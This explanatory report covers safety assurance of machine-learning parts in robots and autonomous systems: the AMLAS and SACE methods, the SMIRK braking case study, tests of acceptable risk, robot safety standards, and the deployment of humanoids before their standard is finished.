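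The most detailed published test of AMLAS is a Swedish study, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). Borg, Henriksson and colleagues believe it was the first comprehensive use of the method by people other than its developers. Their system, SMIRK, brakes a simulated car for pedestrians on country roads. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network classifies it as a pedestrian or not. A filter then rejects detections that look unlike the training images, so that the car doesn't brake for cones and pyramids. AMLAS required 34 pieces of documentation and evidence even for this simple system.

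The table gives the results on the verification pictures.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per picture, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-picture sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeded the limit on false alarms. With the filter, SMIRK met all three limits, and the team concluded that it satisfied its requirements. But the filter removed 307 false alarms and added 2,762 misses, or about nine misses for each false alarm removed. This could be a good trade, since SMIRK checks at least ten pictures a second and one miss delays it by at most a tenth of a second, while one false alarm might make the car brake hard in traffic. The limits alone don't establish whether that ratio is acceptable.

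The separate verification pictures were essential for discovering this cost. On the developers' internal test pictures, the filter had added only 20 misses.

The published breakdown also contains a defeater. All the extra misses happened within 50 metres, and more than nine in ten were of men. If men and women appear in about equally many of the nearby pictures, as they do in the whole set, the system missed over 8% of nearby men, above the 7% limit for pedestrians in general. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately only for children, the group they considered most troublesome, and the system passed easily for them at 0.8%.

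SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 simulated encounters, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. Both counted as passes because the test required only that the car start braking. Borg and colleagues limit their safety claim to the simulator. Their industrial partners were so wary of liability that the team removed most traces of who had contributed what.

Other applications show where the method is hard to use. A team working on software that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, struggled most with the first two stages, because doctors and engineers first had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment. Engineers completed all six stages for a satellite wildfire alarm by organising the argument around missed fires and false alerts. Clinical use of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer revealed a hazard its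 designers had not listed. The software could correctly report cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue.

AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of machine learning in autonomous systems, mostly covers systems that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to parts that learn by trial and error. The paper uses a simple delivery vehicle as its example and leaves tests on a physical robot to future work.

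### SACE, a method for the whole robot

AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole robot, so someone must write those first. York's companion method, SACE, covers that work in eight stages, from describing where the robot will operate to verifying the finished machine. Hawkins and colleagues issued version 1.1 of SACE in July 2026.

The method divides the safety case into two claims, one for the robot inside its intended surroundings and one for the robot outside them. Most of the early work goes into describing those surroundings in enough detail. A description of an office needs to list glass walls separately from other walls, because a laser scanner may not detect them, and a description of a shuttle bus's route needs to list children separately from adults. For the box-carrying robots, the second claim would cover a robot that rolls through an open loading door into the rain.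 The company would have to show that the robot detects that it has left the warehouse and can respond safely.

Published uses of SACE come from settings where autonomy could keep people away from danger. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (2024) describes a safety case for a robot that would replace manual handling of nuclear material in a sealed box. King and Nair (2025), in *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, report the use of SACE on a defence demonstrator. These projects show that engineers can apply the method to complicated machines, but neither provides a long operating record to compare with their safety arguments, because the nuclear case covers an initial design and the underwater vehicle is a demonstrator.

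The top claim in SACE is that the robot is "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that defining this is extremely challenging, partly because new risks must be weighed against safety benefits. They leave the definition outside their method and assume the developers already have one.

### Three tests of acceptable risk

One widely used definition requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under the British version, a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In symbols, it must act when

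**cost of precaution ≤ k × (reduction in probability × size of harm),**

where k is greater than 1. The law doesn't fix its value. Suppose a better sensor for a warehouse fleet costs €20,000 a year and prevents 0.006 serious injuries a year, which the company values at €1 million each. The benefit is worth €6,000, so the company has to buy the sensor if k is 3.4 or more.

The benefit of running the robots enters this formula only indirectly, when a precaution slows them down and the lost deliveries count as part of its cost. British regulators also generally treat a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the benefit.

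A different test requires the machine to be at least as safe as a competent human. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses this standard for self-driving cars, comparing them with "careful and competent" human drivers. For failures of equal severity, the test requires p ≤ q in the notation of the break-even rule, regardless of the labour saved, h.

Comparing a robot's safety with a person's requires data on how people perform the same task. Waymo can estimate how often people crash on the same streets, but few warehouses have comparable crash records for people pushing carts. Paterson and colleagues also want their road-sign network to recognise stop signs in fog as well as a highly competent driver does. However, their example only compares the fog the network can tolerate with the fog it is likely to encounter. Testing their goal would require measuring how well drivers recognise stop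 signs in the same fog.

A robot that is only as safe as a human operator may also not satisfy the public. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, who noted that society often expects autonomous systems to be safer than human-operated ones.

Medical device regulators explicitly weigh benefit against risk, so they can accept a risky implant if it does patients enough good. ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk, defines benefit as an improvement in a person's health, in patient management or in public health, so a manufacturer can't count lower wage costs as a benefit that offsets an injury. The patient who bears the risk usually also gets the benefit and can refuse the treatment, unlike someone who walks past a warehouse robot.

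The tests can give different results for the same machine. Suppose workers at one site who push carts by hand suffer 0.02 serious injuries a year. The company can choose between two robot fleets that would each save €200,000 a year in labour.

| Test | Fleet with 0.01 injuries a year | Fleet with 0.03 injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Buy the sensor if k ≥ 3.4 | Buy the sensor if k ≥ 3.4 |
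| No worse than a competent human | Pass | Fail |
| Health benefit against health risk | Pass | Fail |
| Break-even rule, counting labour | Pass | Pass |

The last fleet causes €10,000 more harm a year than manual work but saves 20 times that amount in wages, so it passes the break-even rule. It fails the human comparison because a worker's chance of injury rises. It also fails a medical-style test, because the only health benefit it could offer is fewer injuries. The human comparison and the medical-style test could give different results for a care robot that also helps residents walk more.

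### York's missing guidance on risk and benefit

York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy publishes an online Body of Knowledge, a guide to assuring robotics and autonomous systems (RAS). Its objective *4.2.1. Evaluating risks and benefits of RAS operation* tells developers to justify the trade-offs they make between risks and benefits, and to consider the uncertainty in both. In November 2025, the practical guidance under this objective consisted of the words "To be determined".

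The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's entry still had the same three words in March 2026. By July 2026 the index of practical guidance in its *Body of Knowledge* had entries for 4.1.1 and 4.1.2 but none under 4.2, so there is no sign that anybody has filled the gap. The parent page, *4.2 Risk acceptance*, gives only the general advice that some regulators have clear criteria, such as ALARP, and that other cases may need a more ad hoc justification.

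This also matters to users of SACE, because Hawkins and colleagues refer readers who want help with "sufficiently safe" to the same Body of Knowledge.

The methods for a useful entry already exist. Developers could list each benefit and who receives it, then repeat the calculation with pessimistic values. For the fleet with 0.01 expected injuries a year, suppose the test data can't rule out 0.15 and the labour saving might be only €120,000. The extra harm compared with manual work could then be €130,000, which is more than the saving. Since the fleet passes only on the best estimates, the company should collect more data before it commits itself.

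### What standards and law require

A developer who wants a network to perform a safety function, such as stopping a robot before it hits someone, must also satisfy published rules. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires safety functions to meet grades of reliability, whatever technology they use. One common grade, performance level d, allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours.

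Engineers can calculate that figure for a relay or a laser scanner from the failure rates of its components and the way they are connected. A network's dangerous failures depend mostly on what is in front of the camera, and no data sheet lists those failures. The clean-test formula requires 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show a rate of one per million hours. Running continuously, one robot would need 342 years and a fleet of 1,000 would need about four months, provided the software didn't change in the meantime.

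The existing standards leave gaps for mobile robots and humanoids. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that ISO 13482, for care and other service robots, doesn't cover factories. ISO's unfinished *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill the gap for machines that would fall over without active control. DIN, the German standards body, lists explosive atmospheres and nuclear sites among the standard's exclusions, so it might not cover a humanoid inspecting a refinery.

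Three further ISO projects affect these robots. *Robotics* (2024) is the draft revision of ISO 13482, and *Robotics — Safety requirements* would set common rules for service and industrial robots. ISO is also drafting a standard for industrial mobile robots that don't need to balance.

In 2024, ISO and its sister body, the IEC, published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. It sorts AI parts into three groups: those to which engineers can apply existing safety methods, those to which they can apply them with extra measures, and those to which they have no known way to apply them. The report gives advice but sets no requirements. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer.

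The European Union's Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as such systems built into a machine. The law therefore allows learned safety functions if they undergo outside assessment. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training, since one can argue that such a network no longer evolves.

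| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 (industrial robots) | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 (care and other service robots) | 2014 edition; revision still unpublished in April 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 (robots that must balance) | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 (common robot requirements) | Working draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 26058-1 (industrial mobile robots) | Working draft |
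| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI in functional safety) | Published in 2024 as advice |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (its planned successor) | In preparation in 2025 |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Third edition published in 2023 |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Adopted in 2023; due to apply from 20 January 2027 |

### Can a learned part carry a safety function?

Many safety engineers want every learned part to sit behind a conventional safety layer. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) likewise favours safety systems that are independent of the AI. The case for this is strong because engineers can calculate the reliability of a certified scanner, and they can retrain the learned part without repeating the whole safety argument, as the backup controllers in the Simplex design also allow.

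The opposing view starts from the limits of conventional sensors. A scanner measures the distance to an object but can't distinguish a person from a pallet, so it has to stop the robot for both. It also misses glass and anything above or below its beam. Morozov and colleagues report that mobile robots often halt when people are nearby, which disrupts work. A learned detector could let a robot keep moving past a pallet and slow down only for people.

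How much this matters depends on the site. Each of the 20 warehouse robots meets a person about 50 times a working day. If each meeting delays it by eight seconds, it loses under seven minutes a day, which is a small loss in exchange for a simpler safety case. In a crowded hospital corridor with 1,000 meetings a day, the same delay would add up to more than two hours, and a learned safety function would be worth much more effort.

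The two camps are closer than they seem, because a learned part can help without the robot's safety depending on it. The scanner's protection remains when the network fails, as long as the network can only make the robot slower or more cautious. But if the network can shrink the scanner's stopping zone when it detects only pallets, a mistake removes that protection, and the developer needs evidence for the network as strong as the evidence for the scanner. Hardly anyone can supply that evidence yet, so for wheeled robots that can stop safely, adding caution is the better use of learning today.

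### Humanoids at work before their standard

Companies are deploying humanoids without waiting for ISO 25785-1. Rachman and colleagues give a forecast of about 82,000 shipments for 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a lower forecast of more than 50,000 and says international safety standards for these machines are still in development.

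Some makers responded in 2026 by building safety systems and preparing for outside assessment. In June the chip company Nvidia announced Halos for Robotics, a package of safety hardware, software and inspection services. Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* that Agility Robotics was the first company to use it. Agility's humanoids work in factories and warehouses for customers including Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. Nvidia's inspection lab will help companies prepare for certification by bodies such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions.

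Certifiers can assess a humanoid's emergency stop or its safety computer against existing standards, but they have no dedicated international standard for the whole balancing robot until ISO 25785-1 is finished.

The Italian company Generative Bionics has chosen to move more slowly. It combines AI with independent safety-critical controls and a skin of sensors that detect touch and nearby objects. It plans its first tests in a working shipyard for early 2027 and a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030.

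Safety assurance is further along for wheeled robots. According to Fennec's *$30M+ in cost avoidance and deployment six months sooner*, Amazon built the safety case for its Proteus warehouse robot on Fennec's software and put the robot through independent assessment. Fennec sells that software, so its figures for money and time saved are advertising. But the account does show that a large company treats certification as something that can delay a launch by months.

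### Agreement, demonstration and advice

Engineers agree more about method than the unfinished standards suggest. Paterson and colleagues cite a conclusion that safety cases are "the emerging consensus" in industry and academia. Engineers also agree that a network is safe or unsafe only as part of a particular robot in a particular place. They do not agree on what level of risk is acceptable. The specialists at Morozov's workshop asked whether the public, experts, politicians or the people who work with a machine should set that level, but did not answer the question.

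So far, teams have shown that they can write a detailed safety case for a learned part and that doing so exposes problems, but not that robots with such cases injure fewer people. Paterson and colleagues expect their continuing case studies to show whether AMLAS is practical and produces clear arguments, which is separate from whether it prevents accidents.

Much of the rest is advice, such as keeping a safety case up to date while the robot works. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how engineers can attach measurements to individual claims, an approach UL 4600 already includes. The warehouse company could log every stepladder its robots meet. If its safety case allows for one such meeting in 20 years and a robot records one in the first month, the claim is almost certainly wrong, and the company can act before anybody is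 hurt. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, are developing this idea for robots that work beside people, but they write that practical applications "remain scarce".
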